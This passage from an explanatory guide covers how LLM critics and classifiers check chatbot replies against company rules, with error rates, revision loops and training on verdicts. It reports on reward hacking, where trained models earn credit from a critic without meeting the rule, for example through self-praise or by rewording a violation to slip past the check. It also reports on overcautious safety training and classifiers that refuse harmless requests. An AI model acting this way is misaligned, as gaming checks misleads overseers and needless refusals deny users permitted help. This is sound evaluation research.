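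Average accuracy was 96.5%, and every design scored between 92.7% and 98.3%. The prompts look interchangeable on that measure, but they led to different kinds of error:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | about 330 | about 76 |
| Longest | 96.0% | about 249 | about 226 |

Each row covers 12,000 verdicts. With the longest prompt, false rejections tripled and wrong acceptances fell by a quarter. For some models, the extra strictness did almost nothing to reduce wrong acceptances. DeepSeek V4 Pro's false rejections rose from about 4 to 54, and its wrong acceptances also rose slightly, from 19 to 22. The result was much better for gpt-oss-120b, whose false rejections rose from 9 to 25 while its wrong acceptances fell from 16 to 4.

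The wording of the longest prompt probably explains the shift, since these models reason before they answer and the order of reason and verdict therefore can't. Under that prompt, judges were told to reject an answer for a single critical error in its reasoning, even if the final result looked plausible, or for one missing part. Because the prompt was both stricter and longer, the experiment can't separate the effects of strictness and length. The judges may also look more accurate than they would against independent labels, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the right answer where at least 90% of the designs agreed.

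The choice of model mattered most, and reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy or strictness. AI peer reviewers also raised more false alarms on sound papers when given a longer prompt. A sentence the blender shop adds to its prompt to catch one kind of violation can therefore become a new reason to reject good replies.

### Quotations and "not applicable"

Jin and Chen recommend that a critic cite the exact requirement the draft breaks and give a concrete example of the failure. They didn't test this, but Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested a similar requirement in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. When they numbered the sentences of a source document and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell modestly, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

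Giving the judge the right material mattered more. In another of their experiments, telling the judge what requirements an answer had to meet cut false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer. Giving it a plausible but wrong source document raised them from 12.4 to 20.9. If the blender shop's software attaches the wrong order record, the critic will probably report and cite evidence for faults that aren't there.

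Code that checks the critic's quotations against the draft has to allow for small differences. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, includes 1,343 verdicts in which a judge found a violation and quoted the offending words. An exact search found 62% of the quotations. Most of the others had lost their formatting symbols or were slightly shortened or reordered, and only 85 did not occur in the answer at all. Discarding every rejection without an exact match would throw out 421 whose quotations were there in some form, and would miss any real violations among them. Ignoring formatting and sending near matches for a second look avoids most of these losses.

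The critic also has to explain how the quoted words meet each condition of the rule, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 objected to code that was in the draft but didn't break the rule.

Many rules don't apply to most drafts. If a rule requires a warning when a customer reports an injury, a critic that can answer only "violated" or "not violated" may treat a missing warning as a violation even when no customer reported one. Adding "not applicable" gives the critic a correct answer for such cases, and adding "cannot tell" lets it avoid treating "not proven" as "wrong". There is little direct evidence on how much either option helps. Offering them may not be enough, since Mahmud's reviewers were free to abstain and almost never did.

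Software can enforce the "cannot tell" option instead. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a design in which a model judges a claim and rates each passage of evidence. A program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model rated at least one passage as favoring that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". The shop's software could likewise change "violated" to "cannot tell" when the critic quotes nothing from the reply. For a rule about missing content, the critic would instead quote the customer's words that trigger the requirement.

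If the software passes every draft marked "cannot tell", it will miss some violations. The shop wants its refund rule to reject unclear replies, so the software can treat "cannot tell" as a rejection for that rule alone. It can still count those cases separately to show how many rejections come from doubt.

A prompt for the shop could combine these remedies:

> For each rule, first decide whether it applies to this reply. If it does, quote the relevant words and explain whether they meet every condition of the rule. Use only the conditions written in the rule. Then write one of these: violated, not violated, not applicable, cannot tell.

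Nobody has tested this exact wording, so the shop would need to compare it with its old prompt on labelled replies.

### Testing a proposed fix

A wrong objection often leads to a pointless correction, and Jin and Chen turned this into a filter. Whenever a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions of the code on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. There were four possible results:

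- If both versions passed and behaved the same, the fix was unnecessary and the software overturned the rejection.
- If the original passed and the fix failed, the software also overturned the rejection.
- If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, the software went back to the collection's own tests and let the model judge again, up to twice. The rejection stood if that settled nothing.

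The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 55% to 16% on one collection, from 69% to 29% on the largest and from 51% to 24% on the smallest. The average miss rate rose by about 1, 0.1 and 2 points respectively, because some faulty solutions passed the limited tests.

These are the largest reductions of any remedy here, but much of the effect comes from the tests. The filter used each collection's own tests, which are also the usual standard for whether a solution is correct. A team with tests that good could run them on every draft before using a critic, so the result is better evidence for the value of running code than for the value of a proposed fix.

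A customer-service reply has no such tests. The shop could ask the critic for the smallest edit that would make a rejected reply comply, then have a fresh call judge whether the edit changes anything the rule covers. If the critic fixes a supposed refund promise by replacing "usually" with "normally", the rejection was probably wrong. This version is untested, and the fresh call could make mistakes, including overturning correct rejections. Because requests for fixes affected Jin and Chen's models, the shop would be wise to ask for the edit in a separate call, after the verdict is final.

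### A second critic or a second vote

When two critics must both reject a draft before the software does, false rejections can only fall or stay the same. Misses can only rise or stay the same, because either critic can let a violation through. Mahmud's data show how this works with two strong reviewers from different families:

| Arrangement | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
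| Claude Haiku 5.5 alone | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Reject only if both reject | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Majority of these two and gpt-oss-120b | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The pair's only false rejection was the module that contradicts its own specification, so the pair made no false rejections when judged against the written specification. But it missed three more faults than Gemini alone. When either reviewer's rejection was enough to reject a module, Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash together missed no faults, but they rejected 14% of the correct modules.

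The three-way majority has the best balance, with an accuracy of 98.2%, but Mahmud picked that trio after seeing the results. When the trio was chosen using one part of the data and tested on another, accuracy was 97.4%, the same as the best single reviewer's. A few modules account for all these differences.

Disagreements between two critics may be more useful than their combined vote. Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. That left only nine for a simulator or a person to decide.

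Asking the same critic several times didn't help. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, with some randomness in the output, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4's false rejection rate went from 28.9% to 29.8% and its miss rate didn't change, while both of Claude Haiku's error rates rose slightly. All five answers were identical on about 94% of the modules, and GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 modules. If a critic enforces a requirement that isn't in the rules, it will usually do so every time, so the money for extra calls is better spent on a different model.

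## What to do with a rejected draft

When the critic rejects a reply, the blender shop can have the chatbot write a new one, return the reply to the chatbot with the critic's reason, or pass it to a person. The shop can also collect verdicts and train the chatbot on them, which improves later replies but doesn't help the customer who is waiting.

| Response | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generate again | Another draft and another check | Difficult messages keep failing until a bad reply gets through |
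| Revise using the critic's reason | The same, with a longer prompt | A mistaken objection spoils a sound reply |
| Send to a person | Staff time and a delay | Most of the work is false rejections when violations are rare |
| Train on the verdicts | A training run | The chatbot learns to satisfy the critic instead of the rule |

### What generating again achieves

Suppose the chatbot keeps writing new replies until the critic accepts one. Let v be the share of drafts that violate a rule, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate. On any one attempt:

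- The critic accepts a violating draft with probability vm.
- The critic accepts a sound draft with probability (1 − v)(1 − f).
- The critic accepts some draft with probability a = vm + (1 − v)(1 − f).

A second attempt happens only if the critic rejects the first, which has probability 1 − a. If the attempts are independent, the total probability of ending with a violating draft is:

vm + (1 − a)vm + (1 − a)²vm + … = vm ÷ a

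So the share of accepted drafts that violate a rule is:

vm ÷ (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f))

With v = 10%, m = 20% and f = 5%, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.875, or 2.3%. The chatbot needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.875 = 1.14 attempts per accepted reply. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change the 2.3%, because a limit reduces accepted violating drafts and accepted sound drafts by the same factor. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about code that has to pass tests, where no amount of computing power lets resampling overcome the tests' mistakes.

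Regeneration therefore gives more customers a reply but doesn't reduce the share of accepted replies that break the rules. If the shop discarded rejected drafts and sent nothing instead, 2.3% of the replies it sent would still break the rules, and 12.5% of customers would get no reply.

Halving the miss rate lowers the share to 1.2%, and halving the violation rate lowers it to 1.1%. Halving the false rejection rate hardly changes it. The critic affects the share only through the ratio m ÷ (1 − f), so making it stricter lowers the share only if the miss rate falls by a larger factor than the acceptance rate for sound drafts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the equivalent condition for a majority vote over repeated checks. Real judges met that condition on a collection of science questions but not on a collection of mathematics problems, where extra votes made the accepted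 answers less reliable.

### Difficult messages come back

The attempts are rarely independent, because some messages make the chatbot more likely to break a rule on every attempt. Suppose nine in ten messages are easy, with a violation rate of 2%, and one in ten is difficult, with a rate of 82%. The average is still 10%, and the critic's error rates are the same as before.

| Attempts allowed | Violations among accepted replies, equal messages | Violations among accepted replies, mixed messages | Mixed messages left without a reply |
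|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 2.3% | 5.3% | 0% |

When messages vary in difficulty, each extra attempt makes the accepted replies worse on average. The easy messages soon get a sound reply and leave the loop, while the difficult ones stay in, and each new attempt gives the critic another chance to miss a violation. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect in training data, where heavy sampling lets in solutions that a smaller sample would have filtered out.

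Iyengar's figures show how much real tasks vary in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solved problems from a mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give it a 96% chance of at least one right answer. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, since Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same problems. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes as each other. A third of the wrong answers in another collection fooled at least six of eight judges.

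False rejections can repeat too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check agents' work. For each model, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every submission for their task. Making more attempts with such a checker wastes money because it will reject them all.

In the mixed example, difficult messages make up 53% of those left after one rejection and 92% of those left after two. On a difficult message, another attempt has a 17% chance of producing an accepted sound reply and a 16% chance of producing an accepted violation. If a bad reply does noticeably more harm than a good one does good, the shop should stop trying. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on programming exercises, subtracting a penalty for each faulty program that passed its tests. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing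 was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

### Revising with the critic's reason

Regeneration starts afresh, but a revision depends on the rejected draft and the critic's feedback. The formula no longer applies, because revised drafts have their own violation rate and the critic may have a different miss rate on them. The feedback can help the chatbot fix the violation, but it can also lead the chatbot to reword the violation in a way the critic misses. For example, if the critic flags "we'll see you right" as a promise, the chatbot might replace it with "you won't be out of pocket", which makes the same promise and may not be caught.

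The reason given for rejecting a draft needs to be specific. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), two small Qwen models repaired several times as many wrong answers when given a reasoned critique as when told only that the answer was wrong. Asking a model to reconsider with no new information achieves even less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that on tasks with objective answers, asking this way amounts to generating the answer again.

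Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, measured the value of specific feedback on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. Thirty-four models answered and then revised up to four times. These are the shares of answers that met every criterion:

| Model | First answer | After four revisions, no feedback | After four revisions, told which criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
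| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The highest scores are probably inflated, because GPT-4.1 both chose the feedback and graded the revisions. An answer that passed because it contained a kind of error GPT-4.1 tends to miss would count as a success. But the gap between the last two columns is far too large for this bias to explain all of it.

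When the models got feedback on only half of the criteria, they fixed the faults in that half and mostly left the others. A critic whose feedback guides a revision should therefore report every broken rule. This is hard with a long policy, since even the best models in SafePyramid often failed to identify exactly which rules were broken. Showing the chatbot the rules also helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the full checklist but no verdicts.

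#### Perfect feedback is not enough for every model

Some revisions fail because the critic was wrong, and others because the model can't act on a correct complaint. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the second cause in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using code as the critic. The tasks had mechanical requirements, such as an exact word count or a given word in a given position, and the code reported every remaining violation after each draft. They tested nineteen models, allowing up to eight revisions.

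Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Among the other models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8%, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%. When Llama 3.1 8B and other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others, so worse first drafts don't fully explain the gaps.

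If a team uses a strong chatbot, revising a draft in response to a correct and complete complaint is probably no longer the weak point, at least for simple requirements. A team that uses a small model to save money should test the model's revisions separately from its first drafts.

Whether to revise or start again also depends on the model. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared the two approaches on programming tasks with seven models and found that neither was consistently better. Errors in the program's logic were the hardest to repair.

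#### Damage to sound drafts

When a checker wrongly rejects a draft, the chatbot has to revise text that already followed the rules. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models on three sets of questions, having them reconsider their answers without outside feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

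The overall change can hide a lot of damage. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong mathematics answers and spoiled 44 right ones, a large net gain, but those 44 were 19% of the answers it had got right. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 reading answers and spoiled 159. Zhang gives the balance as:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × damage rate)

The shop's 670 monthly rejections contain 180 violating replies and 490 sound ones. Revision must therefore repair violating replies at more than 2.7 times the rate at which it spoils sound ones, or it will spoil more replies than it fixes. If it repairs 90% and spoils 10%, it fixes 162 replies and spoils 49. The critic's second check will catch some of the 49, but a spoiled reply may not break any rule. For example, a revision could withdraw the approved £60 refund, which no rule forbids.

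Telling a model that it may keep its draft can protect correct answers, but the model may keep wrong ones too. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo 3 7B could keep or change each of its mathematics answers. It kept all 1,301 that the software could read, although only 533 were right. But on the reading questions, more forceful instructions to reconsider increased the number of right answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

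A more promising safeguard is to give the chatbot the critic's quotation and explanation and ask for the smallest edit that removes the problem. The revised reply still needs a check against every rule on the list, because an edit that fixes one violation can introduce another.

### When to stop and ask a person

Most of the benefit of revision comes early. In *RefineBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 met every criterion in 81.7% of its answers after one guided revision and 94.3% after two. On the exact-length tasks, however, several models kept improving into the later rounds.

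A repeated draft is a good sign that the loop is stuck. Jiang and colleagues found that the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one in 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task. Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower with maximum repetition than with none, after adjusting for how close each draft was to the target.

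Deleting the earlier conversation doesn't reliably help a model that keeps repeating itself. In selected cases that required an exact length, it made two small models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made a model more likely to repeat itself.

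There is little evidence on handing cases to a person. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist used one model to check another's proofs and treated each objection as a lead to investigate. Many objections were false alarms about notation or unnecessary generality. The economist had to sort them by hand and didn't measure how often the sorting was wrong.

The workload is easier to estimate. If each case takes two minutes, reviewing all 670 rejections would take the shop's staff about 22 hours a month, and nearly three-quarters of that time would go on sound replies. One automatic revision before the handover should remove many of the easy cases. The shop could use this sequence:

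1. Return the reply to the chatbot with every broken rule, the critic's quotations and the facts from the order record. Ask for the smallest edit that complies.
2. Check the revision against all the rules in a fresh call that doesn't include the earlier verdict.
3. If the critic rejects the revision, or the chatbot returns the same text, send both versions to a person with the critic's reasons.
4. Have the person also read a random sample of the accepted revisions. The error rates measured on first drafts don't apply to them.
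5. Keep each decision as a labelled example, and correct the rule if the same false rejection keeps coming back.

For a rule such as the ban on asking for passwords, where one bad reply could do serious harm, the shop may prefer to skip the revision and send the case straight to a person.

### Training on the verdicts

The checker's verdicts can also serve as scores in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it write several answers and adjusting it toward the ones that score best. After release, the checker then needs to run less often or has fewer violations to catch.

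Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI published an early version of this method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted a chatbot that refused dangerous requests briefly and politely but still answered harmless ones. They broke a detailed policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user's request", instead of using broad principles like those of Constitutional AI.

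A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The policy determined which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request, and software chose weights that made the ideal answers score highest. The group then added the result to an ordinary score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number derived from the grader's probabilities, and each w is its weight. The researchers labelled just 518 answers by hand, which they used to tune the grader's prompts. People who knew the policy well then compared three versions of the chatbot:

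| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the other two columns. Rule-based rewards scored higher than the human labels mainly because they led to fewer needless refusals, though they also let through slightly more unsafe content. Their lead over the chatbot with no safety training is only 1.3 points, within the margin of error. The method also needed a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the labelled statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

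### When the model learns to satisfy the critic

Training a chatbot against a critic rewards the drafts the critic accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. If the critic accepts a vague sentence as the required safety warning, the chatbot can learn to write that sentence. This is **reward hacking**, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

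Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two sources of the problem. A critic may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the criteria may leave out something important even when the critic applies them correctly. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric (a list of criteria for scoring the answer). One training critic was weak (GPT-4o mini) and the other much stronger (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training, checked the results.

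#### Credit for unmet criteria

At regular intervals, the group looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for and counted how many of those credits all three panel members rejected.

| Training critic | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

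With the weak critic, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The stronger critic gave undeserved credit about a seventh as often, but made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, it gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement (for example, an apology when a rule also requires a warning). In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer hadn't said. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim.

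Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the second of these habits on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. After they had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 70%. Their remedy scores whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest score. Together with other changes, including revising the rubric during training, this raised accuracy on a set of medical questions by 6 to 20 points.

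A model trained against a critic can learn to exploit a single quirk in its scoring. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one irrelevant feature to an ordinary critic's score. The small model they trained learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. When the bonus was for self-praise, the model's score on a medical benchmark fell to 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The model tended to learn the exploit sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers.

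Reward hacking can also make the live check look better as it gets worse. Suppose training halves the violation rate in the earlier example from 10% to 5%, but the remaining violations are ones the critic tends to miss, so its miss rate rises from 20% to 50%. The critic now rejects 7.3% of drafts instead of 12.5%, but the share of violations among accepted replies has risen from 2.3% to 2.7%. After training on its critic's verdicts, the shop needs new human labels and would be wise to use a different critic for the live check.

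#### Criteria that leave out what matters

A more accurate critic can't make up for an incomplete list of rules, because it can't catch a fault that no rule covers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger critic to the original model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without it.

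On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to whether it was correct or left something out. The model could therefore raise its score by writing more, though the study doesn't show that the weighting caused these changes.

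Replacing the weak critic with the strong one reduced the harm but did not remove it. The loss in overall quality shrank from 2.3 points to about 1.0 on medical questions, and from 1.7 to 0.3 on science. The panel consists of models, which may share some of the training critic's blind spots, so these figures can't replace human judgement.

The shop's rules also mostly cover what a reply must contain or avoid, with little about whether it helps the customer. A chatbot trained on these rules alone might apologise at length and recite every warning without quite answering the question. OpenAI's method scored helpfulness separately, which should limit this problem.

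#### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the list of criteria harder to exploit by removing a random share of them at each training step, before calculating the score. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. All the answers to the same question are scored against the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. The final evaluation uses the full list.

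The group trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the critic, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on separate medical and science benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest, 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over the last third of the training steps compared.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
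| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science, and the largest medical gain at any model size was 3 points. Removing 60% of the criteria left the medical score slightly below that of ordinary training. Similar criteria can weaken the effect, because one may keep rewarding a trick after the other is removed. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, improved the results further in both subjects.

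The method slows the decline but doesn't fully prevent it. On science questions, the model trained with 50% dropout still fell 16 points from its best score, against 22 points without dropout. Stopping training without dropout at its best point would have given 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the dropout model ended with. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training critic's scores keep rising. Yang and colleagues found the peak with a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training critic, which is affordable for occasional checks.

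Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could combine it with dropout, though neither group tried that. Both groups used criteria for good medical and scientific answers, so it is unknown whether dropout is safe for an absolute prohibition, which would go unenforced whenever the software removed it.

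## Choosing between a critic and a trained classifier

As the blender shop's staff review rejected replies, they collect labelled examples. With enough of these, the shop could train a classifier to replace the critic. It could also use a **decision model**, which reads written rules like a critic but returns only probabilities, like a classifier.

| | Critic | Decision model | Trained classifier |
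|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled drafts needed | A few hundred, for testing | A few hundred, for testing | Thousands or tens of thousands, plus a test set |
| Changing a rule | Edit the text and retest | Edit the text and retest | Make new examples, retrain and retest |
| Cost per draft | Highest | Very low | Very low |
| Delay | Half a second to many seconds | A fraction of a second | A fraction of a second |
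| Adjusting strictness | Reword the prompt | Move a threshold | Move a threshold |
| Explanation | Yes | No | No |
| Unfamiliar drafts | Can apply a written rule to them | Can apply a written rule, with less evidence on how well | Often unreliable |

### Labels, rule changes and thresholds

Suppose the shop needs 20,000 labelled replies to train a classifier. If each label takes a minute and staff cost $20 an hour, the labels cost about $6,700. If the critic costs one cent per reply and the classifier costs almost nothing to run, the classifier recovers the cost of its labels after about 670,000 replies. At 10,000 replies a month, that would take about five and a half years, and the rules will probably change long before then. A platform that checks 100 million posts a month would recover the same cost within hours.

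The shop's 20,000 replies would also include only about 400 violations, given its base rate of 2%.

Changing the rules takes longer with a classifier than with a critic, because a classifier learns them in training and a critic reads them in its prompt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such change. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, had been blocking almost all biology questions and passing them to a less capable model. To let more harmless questions through, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it again. The update cut the number of biology questions passed to the other model by about 85%. With a critic, the company would still have needed the experts and the tests, but not the new data or the retraining.

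The classifier's advantage is that its strictness can be set with a number. If it returns the probability that a reply breaks a rule, the shop can reject everything above 0.5, or lower the threshold to 0.2 to catch more violations but also wrongly reject more replies. The shop can test every threshold on the same labelled replies without running the classifier again. A critic's strictness depends on how its prompt is worded, and rewording the prompt can change it by an unpredictable amount. Asking the critic how confident it is doesn't solve this, at least with weaker models. Gemma 4, for instance, reported full confidence in nearly all its verdicts on hardware code, whether they were right or wrong.

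### What OpenAI found with a model that reads policies

OpenAI has used both designs on a large scale. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, are critics trained for the job, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI built them from its open gpt-oss models, using a method developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It gave the model policies and content to label, and used reinforcement learning to reward labels that matched human experts' judgements. The model therefore practised reaching a verdict from a policy in its prompt.

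OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if its verdict on every policy was right. The other two tests used user content labelled for harm. One dataset came from OpenAI, and the other, ToxicChat, came from questions people had asked an open chatbot.

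| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI collection, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

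Training mattered far more than size. It raised the score on several policies by 14 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, and the smaller trained model did about as well as gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model at the time. Training raised scores on ordinary harmful content by only 2.5 to 4 points, probably because general models have already learned what people usually mean by harm.

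The 46.3% score understates accuracy on individual policies. If each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, it would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so the actual figure per policy is unknown. The larger model did much worse on SafePyramid's policies with exceptions, where it found exactly the right set of rules in only 2% of cases.

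OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison, but the statement deserves some weight because OpenAI had little reason to understate its new model's performance.

Other evidence is mixed. *CompliBench* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether a chatbot had followed its guidelines. A small model trained for the task detected more violations than GPT-5 in every area tested. It also judged whole airline conversations more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest general model, though its accuracy was only 51.5%. By contrast, *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that language models with no training for the task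 matched or beat specialised tools on nearly every task, at a much higher cost. Training on the exact task seems to help a good deal, but specialised tools are not necessarily better than general models.

#### A small model in front

For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that decide whether content belongs to the subject. These are tuned to miss very little, so they also flag plenty of harmless content. OpenAI's reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, then reads only the flagged content and applies the detailed policy. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some of the company's launches.

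The company sometimes shows the user the content before the reasoning model has finished checking it, then steps in if the model finds a problem. This removes the delay, but it suits some rules better than others. If the shop's critic finds a mistaken refund promise ten seconds after the customer has read it, the shop may still have to pay. A late check works better for a rule about tone, because staff can apologize afterward.

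### Designs in between

Two other designs are meant to combine written rules with the speed of a trained model. One trains the model to apply rules that were not in its training data, and the other uses the rules to produce the training data.

#### DynaGuard

DynaGuard takes the first approach. Hoover and colleagues trained it on 40,000 conversations from their own collection of policies and 40,000 examples of ordinary harmful content, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more. To label the policy conversations, they had GPT-4o judge one rule at a time, since general models do best that way, and combined the verdicts. People who checked a sample of 743 agreed with 92.6% of the labels. DynaGuard had to learn to read the whole policy at once, which is harder.

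None of the rules in the test set appeared in training. On 543 handcrafted test conversations, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini and 60.7% for the same model before this training. Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's 2023 model, scored 13.1%, probably because a rule such as "Do not give discounts" is very different from the conventional harms in its training.

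Another of the group's experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model to separate the effects of the training data. These are F1 scores on the new policies and on WildGuard, a collection of conventional harmful content:

| Training | New policies | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 41.0% |
| Harmful content only, with reasoning | 33.3% | 79.6% |
| Policies only, verdicts without reasoning | 75.9% | 53.2% |
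| Policies only, with reasoning | 75.4% | 68.0% |

Learning about harmful content hardly helped the model apply a company's rules. Reasoning made no difference on new rules of a familiar kind, but it added almost 15 points on content unlike the training examples. Reasoning is therefore worth keeping for a team that expects unfamiliar drafts, even if it seems unnecessary on the team's own test set.

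DynaGuard can also skip its reasoning, which lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 score on the new policies only from 73.1% to 72.5%. The software can still request an explanation after the verdict, so DynaGuard needs to write one only when a draft fails. When Ministral 8B, a small chatbot, revised its answers using DynaGuard's explanations, its score on a test of following instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other safety models produced no improvement.

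DynaGuard's drop to 64% accuracy on records of agents at work showed that it is still only moderately good at unfamiliar tasks. A team that adopts such a model needs to test it on the team's own rules.

#### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed and what isn't. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain chemical weapons. With synthetic examples, nobody has to collect thousands of real violations, which would be hard to find and, with weapons, dangerous to produce. When a rule changes, the company can generate new examples instead of relabelling old ones, though it still has to retrain the classifier.

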